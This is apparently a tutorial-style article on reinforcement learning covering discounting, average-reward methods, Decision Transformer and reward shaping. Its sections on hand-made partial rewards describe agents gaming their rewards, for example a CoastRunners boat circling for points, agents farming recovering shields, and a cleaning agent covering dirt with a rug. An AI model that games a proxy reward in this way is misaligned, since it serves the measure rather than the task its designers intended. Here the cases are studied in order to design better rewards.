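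Some experimental evidence supports dropping γ. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an actor-critic algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) found in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* that SAC did poorly on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, with the default γ of 0.99. SAC could solve the task with a carefully tuned γ, but the result was quite sensitive to the value. Their average-reward version has no γ to tune. It did well on Swimmer and learned faster than three earlier average-reward algorithms across six robot tasks.

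### What average reward costs

With γ below 1, each Bellman update is a contraction. Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* that without γ, the update is not a contraction under any measure of distance, and the Bellman equation has more than one solution. In the three-state loop, the values 1, −1 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 11, 9 and 10. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change which action looks best, but because the equation doesn't determine that constant, the estimates can drift during training. Adamczyk and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the estimate for one fixed state and action from all the others.

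Tian and colleagues instead require the values to average zero over the states the policy visits. Estimating this correction requires multiplying two averages, and using the same sample for both would bias the result, so their main algorithm uses two independent runs. How much data it needs depends on a condition number, which is small when the agent moves slowly between parts of the environment or when the features barely distinguish states. Halving that number multiplies the data requirement by 4, compared with 16 for several earlier methods. This comparison is not exact because the papers define the number somewhat differently. The proof covers evaluating a fixed policy rather than finding the best one.

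Average-reward methods also depend on which states the agent can reach. If a robot can fall into a pit and never get out, its long-run average reward depends on whether it falls, so a single number no longer describes the policy. Most average-reward algorithms assume that this can't happen. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, point out that the assumption fails for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that can't stand up after a fall. Discounted values are well defined even when the agent can get stuck, although no algorithm can guarantee a good policy if one early mistake is irreversible.

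Even when every state is reachable, an agent may fail to leave a bad one. Wan and colleagues trained a humanoid to stand up without resetting it, and found that one algorithm stayed in a small, poor region for long periods. Resetting the humanoid at random, with at most a 1% chance per step, tripled SAC's improvement over random actions. These algorithms all used discounting, so the difficulty comes from continuing tasks themselves, and removing γ wouldn't solve it.

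Tasks that end pose a different problem. Researchers often represent the end of an episode as a final state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. Dewanto and Gallagher note that every policy then has an average reward of zero, because a finite reward is averaged over infinitely many steps. A robot that reaches the end of the corridor in 4 moves ties with one that takes 400, and if the final state is certain to be reached, rewards earned on the way don't affect the ranking. A designer can break such ties by also comparing differential values, and then further criteria if those tie too.

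Dewanto and Gallagher's other remedy is to send the agent back to the start after each episode, as they did in their gridworld experiment. The faster robot then has the higher average reward per step. But this can also change which policy is best. If one policy earns 1 in a 2-step episode and another earns 3 in a 10-step episode, the second earns more per episode but the first earns more per step.

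Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, encountered this problem with Hopper. Its standard reward combines 1 point for each step without a fall, the forward speed and a small penalty for large actions. They treated a fall as a move back to the starting position and subtracted the average reward in SAC's updates, though they kept a γ below 1. The robot learned to dive forward, fall and start again, because diving is faster than hopping. In most runs it got a higher average reward than ordinary SAC, but it collected fewer than 1,000 points between falls, about what it would get in an ordinary episode by standing still. Removing the 1 point per step and subtracting 500 points for each fall restored normal hopping.

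The reset penalty is therefore a new setting, and its best value varies between tasks. Farrahi and Mahmood used 500 for Hopper, 100 for a two-legged walker, and 50 for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Wan and colleagues compared penalties of 1 and 100, and excluded the penalty from the scores. With TD3, the higher penalty reduced the humanoid's falls from 275 to 6 per 10,000 steps and raised its reward per step from 6.2 to 7.8, but it lowered the four-legged robot's reward per step from 6.9 to 4.3. Adamczyk and colleagues set the penalty automatically from the average of recent rewards, but call the best choice an open question.

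### Reward centering

A designer can also keep γ and subtract the average reward anyway. Naik, Wan and colleagues call this reward centering. It relies on a result of Blackwell's from 1962, which splits a discounted value into three parts:

v(s) = r(π)/(1−γ) + differential value of s + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

The first part is the same in every state, so it can't help the agent choose an action, but it grows quickly with γ. The three-state loop shows how much larger it can be than the differences that matter:

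| γ | Ordinary values of A, B and C | Values after centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

An ordinary agent has to learn the large part of the value that all states share separately for each state, which is why a γ close to 1 requires accurate estimates. With reward centering, the agent stores the average reward once and uses its value function only for the differences between states.

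Naik and colleagues tested centering with Q-learning on a queueing problem, in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priorities. At a γ of 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centering and 0.5 with it. Ordinary Q-learning did worse at high γ, while the centered version kept improving up to γ = 1. Centering also removed the effect of adding a constant c to every reward. In a continuing task, this constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, but without centering it adds c/(1−γ) to every value.

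The results on larger tasks were less clear. Wan and colleagues first trained four algorithms without centering. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the humanoid's gain over random actions by 42% to 75%, but TD3 and SAC did about eight times better on Swimmer. Adding 100 to every reward made TD3 worse than random on the four-legged robot. Centering removed the harm from added constants and made the losses at high γ much smaller, though performance still often fell. Wan and colleagues concluded that γ is still worth tuning.

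They also report that centering improved SAC by an average of 158% across 15 robot tasks. Nearly all of that comes from Swimmer without resets, where the improvement was 2,273%. The average over the other 14 tasks is 7%.

Centering doesn't carry over to episodic tasks, where subtracting a constant from every reward can change the task. If an agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, its average reward is −1. After centering, every reward is zero, so reaching the goal no longer improves the agent's return.

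Researchers are still extending average-reward methods to do what discounted methods already can. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced the first average-reward algorithms that learn a whole distribution instead of only a mean. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant progress on guarantees for limited data but says many fundamental statistical questions remain open.

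### Asking a sequence model for a return

In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different way to drop γ, called upside-down reinforcement learning. Ordinary value-based agents predict the return from an action, whereas an upside-down agent takes the desired return and the time available as inputs and outputs an action. It learns by treating each past episode as a correct example of how to get the return that episode produced.

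Decision Transformer applies a similar idea to recorded data, using the type of neural network behind modern language models. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, train it as follows:

1. For each step of each recorded episode, they add up the rewards from that step to the end, without discounting. This sum is the return-to-go.
2. They write the episode as a sequence of return-to-go, state and action, repeated for every step.
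3. They train the network to predict each recorded action from the current return-to-go and state and a limited number of earlier steps, such as 30.

To use the trained model, the designer enters a target return and the starting state. The model outputs an action, the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target, and the process repeats. In the corridor, a successful episode has a return-to-go of 1 at every step before the goal and a failed one has 0, so the designer sets the target to 1.

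Schmidhuber presented the absence of sensitive discount factors as an advantage of his method. Chen and colleagues similarly write that their method avoids bootstrapping and also avoids discounting, which "can induce undesirable short-sighted behaviors". Their claim about discounting is correct in the limited sense that the model has no γ and its return-to-go is the same undiscounted sum that designers usually report.

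Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer mainly with CQL, a bootstrapping method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low for actions missing from the data. On nine datasets from simulated walking robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9, where 100 is the score of an expert policy. On Atari games, where 100 is the score of a professional player, Decision Transformer did better on Breakout (268 compared with 211) but far worse on Q*bert (15 compared with 104). The Decision Transformer scores are averages of only three runs, and the two methods differ in much more than discounting, so the results do not show that removing γ caused the gains.

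Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which a network imitated only the episodes with the highest returns and took no target as input. With plenty of data, this could match or beat other methods for learning from recorded data. On one dataset for a two-legged walker, imitating the best 10% scored 78.8, while Decision Transformer scored 74.0. Much of the benefit may therefore come from copying good episodes, but the best percentage to copy is another setting that the designer must find by testing.

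### When a high return was luck

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. A model is trained on a dataset with 500 episodes of each choice, in which about 50 of the gambles paid 10. If the designer asks for a return of 10, the model gambles every time, because every matching episode contains the gamble, and it earns 1 on average. If the designer asks for 5, the model takes the certain reward.

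More data would not help, because the model has learned exactly what its training asks for:

P(a | s, R) = P(R | s, a) × P(a | s) / P(R | s)

The left side is the probability that the recorded agent took action a, given that it later earned R. A good decision depends on the returns that can follow from a, including the bad ones, but the training signal omits those once the designer has fixed R.

In 2022, David Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting loss of return. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, a fraction α of recorded episodes earned the requested return, and each step has a probability of at most ε of departing from its usual outcome. With unlimited data and a target that the program updates correctly, the model's return over H steps falls short of the requested return by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². In a fully predictable environment, ε is zero and the model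 achieves the requested return. With ε at 0.001, α at 0.1 and 100 steps, the limit is 120, which provides no useful guarantee because the largest possible return is 100.

Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba proposed a remedy in the same year. They group episodes so that an episode's group does not reveal how lucky the agent was, then replace each episode's return with its group's average. In the example, all gambles would be assigned a return of about 1 and all safe choices a return of 5, so asking for the highest return would produce the safe choice. The method has to learn the grouping, which adds another model that can be wrong.

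### Combining parts of different episodes

The best behaviour may not appear in any single recorded episode. Suppose an agent goes left from state A in one episode, which ends with a reward of 1. In a second episode, it goes right from A, passes through state M and ends with no reward. In a third, it starts elsewhere, reaches M and takes a different exit, which gives a reward of 10. The best plan from A is to go right to M and then take that exit, but no recorded episode contains that whole path.

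A bootstrapping agent can find this plan. It learns from the second episode that M is worth 10, and the next update passes that value back to going right from A. Decision Transformer's training data contains only returns of 0 and 1 from A. If the designer asks for a return of 10, the model has to extrapolate and may well go left, because that action had the higher return. Brandfonbrener's limit doesn't help here, because α is zero.

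Chen and colleagues did obtain shortest paths on a small graph after training only on random walks. In that experiment, the model generated the highest plausible return at each node instead of working from a single fixed target. Later researchers have tried to make such combinations more reliable by replacing recorded returns with learned values, which brings back bootstrapping and usually a discount factor.

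### Choosing the target

Training can be as sensitive to the target return as to γ. In the gambling example, raising the target from 5 to 10 lowers the average reward from 5 to 1. The right target also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged at any γ, but if the designer forgets to double the target, it becomes half as high relative to the rewards. If the designer adds partial rewards, the target has to include them. In a new environment, the highest achievable return is usually unknown, so the designer has to find a good target by trial and error.

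In a 2024 comparison by Prajjwal Bhargava and colleagues, Decision Transformer needed more data than CQL but was the better choice when rewards were sparse or the data was poor. CQL did better when the data was poor and the environment was also highly random.

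## How hand-made partial rewards go wrong

After deciding how to add up rewards, a designer still has to decide what to reward. A reward for the final result alone is often too sparse, as in the 100-cell corridor. In the game NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way* that agents succeed so rarely that rewarding only success gives them nothing to learn from.

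In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PPO for 3,000 episodes on DoorKey, a task in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Agents rewarded only at the goal ended with a success rate of 2.3%, while agents with hand-tuned partial rewards reached 100%. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has also used simple partial rewards.

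An agent may collect partial rewards without making progress. NetHack agents commonly train on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

### Four common forms

The likely failure depends on the form of the reward:

| Form | Example | Typical failure |
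|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | +1 for each step nearer | The agent retreats so that it can approach again. |
| Milestone bonus | +0.2 for picking up a key | The agent repeats the milestone or goes out of its way for it. |
| Per-step bonus or penalty | +1 for each step without a fall | The agent delays the end of the episode, or fails early to escape a penalty. |
| Weighted sum of attributes | Speed, minus collisions, minus lane changes | The agent accepts a disaster on one attribute for small gains on another. |

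Giving each bonus only once can stop an agent from repeating a milestone, but Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can still change which route is best. Suppose a goal worth 10 is 20 steps away, and γ is 0.99. Going straight there is worth 8.2 after discounting. If a bonus of 3 lies ten steps in the wrong direction, 30 steps from the goal, collecting it first is worth 9.4, so the agent takes the detour and reaches the goal in 40 steps instead of 20.

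### Circling instead of finishing

Suppose a designer gives an agent 1 for each step nearer the goal, nothing for stepping away, and 10 for reaching the goal. An agent that steps forward and back collects 1 on every second step. With γ at 0.99, this is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²) ≈ 50

An agent next to the goal can finish and collect 11, or step back and start the cycle, which is worth 49.7, so it never finishes. The goal reward would have to exceed about 49 for the agent to finish, or about 499 if γ were 0.999. At a γ of 0.95, the cycle is worth only 9.7 and the agent finishes, so a designer who tested the reward at 0.95 would not see the problem.

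Subtracting 1 for each step back removes the incentive to step back and forth, because the reward for each approach then has to offset the penalty for a retreat. Potential-based shaping, covered in the next section, makes the two cancel exactly.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this loop in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning rewards whenever it moved closer to the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their description in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and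 Russell, 1999) later traced several well-known failures of this sort to partial rewards that lack the potential-based form.

The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20% higher than human players' and higher than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

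The game's makers chose how points were awarded, and OpenAI's mistake was using those points as the training reward. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a partial reward that made going in circles, rather than finishing the race, the best policy. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. A designer therefore can't find such a loop by reading the reward function alone.

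Dharna and colleagues also report a case from a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The benchmark's designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields recover over time, and the agents learned to let them recover and damage them again instead of destroying the units.

### Per-step rewards and the end of an episode

A fixed reward or penalty on every step can cause problems even though it treats all actions alike, because an agent that can affect when the episode ends can also affect how many of these rewards or penalties it receives.

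Suppose the agent loses 1 on every step and gains 10 at a goal 50 steps away. A cliff is two steps away, and jumping off it gives a reward of −20 and ends the episode. Without discounting, walking to the goal gives a return of −40 and jumping off the cliff gives −22, so the agent jumps. Raising the goal reward to 100 makes walking to the goal the best choice, with a return of 50, but an agent in training may not discover this, because it may learn to jump before it first reaches the goal. Until then, it can compare jumping only with wandering, which gives a return of −200 if the episode lasts 200 steps.

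A per-step bonus has the opposite effect. If the agent gains 1 on every step and 10 at the goal, walking straight there gives a return of 60, while waiting until the last of the 200 steps to reach it gives 210. The one-legged robot Hopper receives this kind of bonus, and it could earn about 1,000 points in an ordinary episode by standing still.

Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the general rule that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. This covers fixed-length and continuing tasks, but not tasks that stop at a goal or a failure. A designer who copies a per-step reward from a fixed-length task to one that ends on failure may therefore change what the agent prefers.

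A per-step penalty can also be the right reward. If the designer wants the agent to reach a goal quickly, and every episode ends at the goal, a reward of −1 per step makes the return equal to minus the time taken. Knox recommends designing rewards so that their sum has a plain meaning like this one.

### Weighted sums and careless driving

Self-driving cars have to make progress, avoid collisions, obey the rules and keep passengers comfortable. Designers usually score each of these and add up the weighted scores, so the weights determine how much of one the car will give up for another.

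*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight checks for hand-made partial rewards. One check compares the returns of two outcomes whose ranking everyone would agree on. Knox, the paper's lead author, calls this the most powerful method he knows. The paper compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. If the reward is 1 point for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that completes four stretches before crashing earns 3, while the parked car earns 0. Of nine published reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return.

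The check can also show how much risk a reward function encourages. A 2018 reward function for crossing intersections gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. Ten safe crossings offset one crash, so ignoring the small step penalty, a car that crashes less than once in 11 attempts scores better than one that never sets off. Another reward function, from 2019, gives up to 1 per step for speed and −10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset a crash.

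These rewards also specify how to drive. Knox found that 13 of 19 papers gave partial rewards for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane or keeping away from other vehicles. Such advice is usually sensible, but a car may need to leave the centre of its lane to get around an obstacle. Knox studied eight of the 13 papers in detail. None separated the partial rewards from the reward for the actual task, and none used a recognised method to ensure that the partial rewards left the best policy unchanged. Three reported their results as total reward, which could rise because the car followed the advice more closely, even if it did no better at the task.

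Knox also lists discounting as a source of misalignment. If a car gains 1 for each step of progress and loses 50 for a crash, a γ of 0.99 reduces the penalty for a crash 400 steps ahead to 0.9, less than the reward for one step of progress now.

Knox advises first writing a reward that measures outcomes, then adding partial rewards separately if the agent needs them. The designer can plot both totals during training and see whether the agent is gaining partial rewards while getting worse at the task. The partial rewards can also have their own discount factor.

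A weighted sum can also fail because it omits something. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent to clean a 5-by-5 grid, using a sensor that counted the cells with no visible dirt. The agent could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Its final policy covered two patches and delivered none to the bin. Osei then penalised covering dirt and ending an episode while still carrying dirt, and the new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. It also trained for 60% more episodes and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalties may not explain all of the improvement.

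### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Designers usually choose their weights by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Trial and error can lead to the reward overfitting described in the first section.

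Booth and colleagues tested this on a small task adapted from the 2009 study by Singh, Lewis and Barto. An agent lives on a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and only drinking cures that. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

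| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The metric itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best with γ = 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best with γ = 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good with γ = 0.8, poor with 0.99 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Good with DDQN, poor with A2C | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Submitted by one expert | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

The researchers tried nine values for each number and dropped the combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes and ranked the functions by the metric. Then they changed γ or the learning rate and ranked the reward functions again.

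The rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, and 0.04 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a τ of 0.11. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that two randomly chosen reward functions keep their order 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

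These figures may overstate the problem, because random variation between runs also changes the rankings, and a good deal of that variation remains with ten runs. Changing γ can also change which policy a reward favours, so not all of the reshuffling comes from learning. But the largest differences held up when the researchers repeated the comparisons with 1,000 runs. The reward function in the table's fourth row produced about 94,000 hunger-free steps over all of training with γ at 0.8, and about 13,000 with γ at 0.99.

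Booth and colleagues then compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts had written by hand. PPO and A2C, both actor-critic methods, agreed slightly, with a τ of 0.25. For the other five pairs, τ was between −0.08 and 0.13. The most extreme reward function gave 232,055 hunger-free steps with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. Picking the most extreme case had exaggerated the difference, but the averages still differed ninefold.

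The best reward for γ = 0.99 is the metric, scaled down and shifted by a constant. The shift doesn't change which policy is best, because every episode lasts 200 steps. The metric was also the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. Partial rewards therefore don't always help, even with speed of learning.

Overfitted rewards can also mislead researchers who compare algorithms. Suppose they tune a reward for a complete algorithm, then remove one component to see whether it matters. Performance may fall only because the reward no longer suits the reduced algorithm.

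### How experts choose the numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, work on the same task for an hour. Each chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten whose agents did best on the metric earned a bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the metric alone, but 97% of the participants added partial rewards. They tried about four reward functions each.

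The researchers tested whether each submitted reward function described the task correctly by calculating its best policy and scoring that policy on the metric. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) would have led even a perfect learner to the wrong behaviour in some layouts.

To check for overfitting, the researchers looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward function that gave at least 20,000 more hunger-free steps, out of a possible million, with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward function that gave 138,092 hunger-free steps with DDQN and submitted one that gave 1,031. The test was fairly easy to meet, because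 the required margin was small and any one of the three algorithms was enough, and the study covered only one task.

The wrong reward functions mostly came from ranking the four conditions from best to worst and giving each a number to match, which 83% of the participants did. The expert in the last row of the table reasoned that having neither need was best, being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, and having both needs was worst. That ranking makes sense for single moments, but the agent adds up the numbers over time, so a long stay in a mediocre condition can earn a higher total than a short stay in a good one.

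In the hardest layout, where food and water were nine steps apart, the best policy was to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that leaves the water and doesn't become thirsty on the way earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps to the food, then 1 per step for about ten steps of eating. When it becomes thirsty, it loses 0.35 once and then 1 on each of the nine steps back. The round trip yields about 3.4 over 29 steps, or 0.12 per step. Staying at the water yields close to 0.3 per step, and still 0.17 if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time.

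Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them explained why a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write the reward function instead. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, a description of a task and asked for a reward function in Python. They then trained a PPO agent with it. In a second version, they first trained the agent for 500 episodes, reported the results to the language model and asked for a revision, up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs on five of their grid tasks:

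| Task | Sparse reward only | Hand-made | Model, one attempt | Model, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8-by-8 | 2.3% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

Partial rewards helped most on the first three tasks, where the agent has to complete several stages in order and rarely does so by chance. On LavaGap and FourRooms, which mainly test navigation, agents given only the sparse reward did best.

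Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the single-attempt rewards. One was a per-step reward large enough to outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. A reward function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every forward move, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. With γ at 0.99, a steady 0.02 per step adds up to as much as 2 after discounting, while reaching the goal in these tasks is worth at most 1. The other fault was misuse of the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the partial rewards were too small to have any effect.

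A simple program checked for these faults after each trial. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, it warned that the agent might be collecting partial rewards without finishing. If both were below 0.1, it warned that the rewards might be too weak. The language model received these warnings with the results, its previous code and a general list of common mistakes.

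The specific warnings may have contributed little. When the researchers supplied only the numerical results, DoorKey agents reached 68.6% and KeyCorridor agents 11.5%. Adding the general list, without the specific warnings, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap to the full method could be due to chance.

A better first prompt also removed much of the need for revision. When Wang and colleagues gave three language models a complete description of the environment and the list of mistakes from the start, the faults in using the environment disappeared. Revision then changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points across six comparisons, and none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another method wrote two reward functions, revised the better one twice without specific warnings, and kept the best of the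 four. It did at least as well as revision guided by warnings, with the same number of requests and training episodes.

Training was very sensitive to which reward function the language model wrote. The researchers trained DoorKey agents with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. The choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, although with so few functions the true share could be as low as 66%.

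The automatic checks failed on two simulated robots, Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. It flagged every high reward as a sign of cheating, and the language model responded by deleting useful parts of its reward function. On Hopper, the resulting agents scored 525, while agents trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes scored 882. A check based on whether returns were rising or falling stopped the false warnings but did not clearly improve performance on either robot.

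## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus for approaching the goal fails when the agent can retreat and earn it again, as the bicycle agent of Randløv and Alstrøm did. Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999 by making the agent pay for each retreat. The designer gives every state s a score, its potential Φ(s), and adds this reward to each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

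Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a shaping reward F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential Φ the designer picks. Here γ is the task's discount factor, and Φ assigns a number to each state. A badly chosen potential can still make learning much slower.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose the designer of the five-cell corridor gives cells 1 to 4 potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gives the goal a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the goal receives these shaping rewards:

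| Move | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.800 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.630 |
| Cell 3 to cell 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Cell 4 to the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −2.916 |
| Total | | −1.000 |

A robot that goes back from cell 2 to cell 1 once before finishing takes six moves, and its shaping rewards also add up to −1. Its ordinary return is 0.590, compared with 0.729 for the direct walk. Shaping lowers both returns by 1, so the direct walk is still better by 0.139.

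The totals match because each potential along the path appears twice. The move into the state at step t adds γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the discounted sum, and the move out of it subtracts the same amount. Over T steps, only the first and last potentials remain:

Σ γᵗF = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is zero if the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

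The same sum applies from any later state, so the value of each action becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the same. Klassen points out that this subtraction holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original one.

Under potential-based shaping, a loop of L steps that returns to state s earns (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is close to zero when γᴸ is close to 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compare this with a simple bonus for each move toward the goal, with no penalty for moving away. In their 9-by-9 grid, going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns. With the simple bonus and γ at 0.99, repeating this forever is worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching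 the goal. With potential-based shaping, one loop earns at most about 0.06.

Even that 0.06 gives the agent no reason to loop. Looping forever from a state with a potential of −1 earns a discounted total of exactly 1 in shaping rewards, the same as walking to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single moves within a loop can still earn positive rewards. The agent may therefore see a reward for looping at first.

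Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this form is necessary to guarantee that an added reward is safe in every task. For any other added reward that depends only on the transition, there is some task in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. Their result excludes multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which is always safe. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task. Giving the robot 0.01 for each move to the right is not potential-based, but in the five-cell corridor, shuffling back and forth forever would earn only 0.05, far less than reaching the goal. Designers need the potential-based form when they can't check the task this way.

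### Terminal states, time limits and the agent's own γ

When an episode ends, shaping leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) in the return unless the final potential is zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts one step away from both, in a state with a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 1000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent picks the worse ending whenever γ is above about 0.10.

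Giving no shaping reward on the final move does not solve this. The agent would keep the shaping reward it gained by reaching the state before the end, and that state's potential could also be misleadingly high. Setting the terminal potential to zero makes the agent lose all the shaping reward it has gained, as the robot did when it lost 4 points on entering the goal. A state needs a potential of zero only when the episode ends there, so the designer can use its ordinary potential whenever the agent passes through.

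When a time limit stops an episode, Grześ treats the last state as terminal and sets its potential to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential there, which leaves an error of at most about 4% of the largest potential after 324 steps at a γ of 0.99. The right choice depends on how the algorithm handles the cut-off. If it assigns no value to what comes after, the potential should be zero. If it bootstraps from the value of the last state, shaping has already lowered that value by Φ(s_T). The ordinary potential is then needed to cancel the difference, and setting it to zero would leave the difference in the update.

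The shaping reward must also use the same γ as the agent's own updates, as *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) specifies. Otherwise the potentials of the states along the path do not cancel. The next section works out what remains.

### Shaping as a first guess at the values

If shaping changes no preference between policies, it may seem odd that it can speed up learning. The explanation comes from Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, who compared two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its estimate for each action starts higher by Φ(s). For the same move, the two agents calculate these errors:

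shaped: [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

initialised: r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

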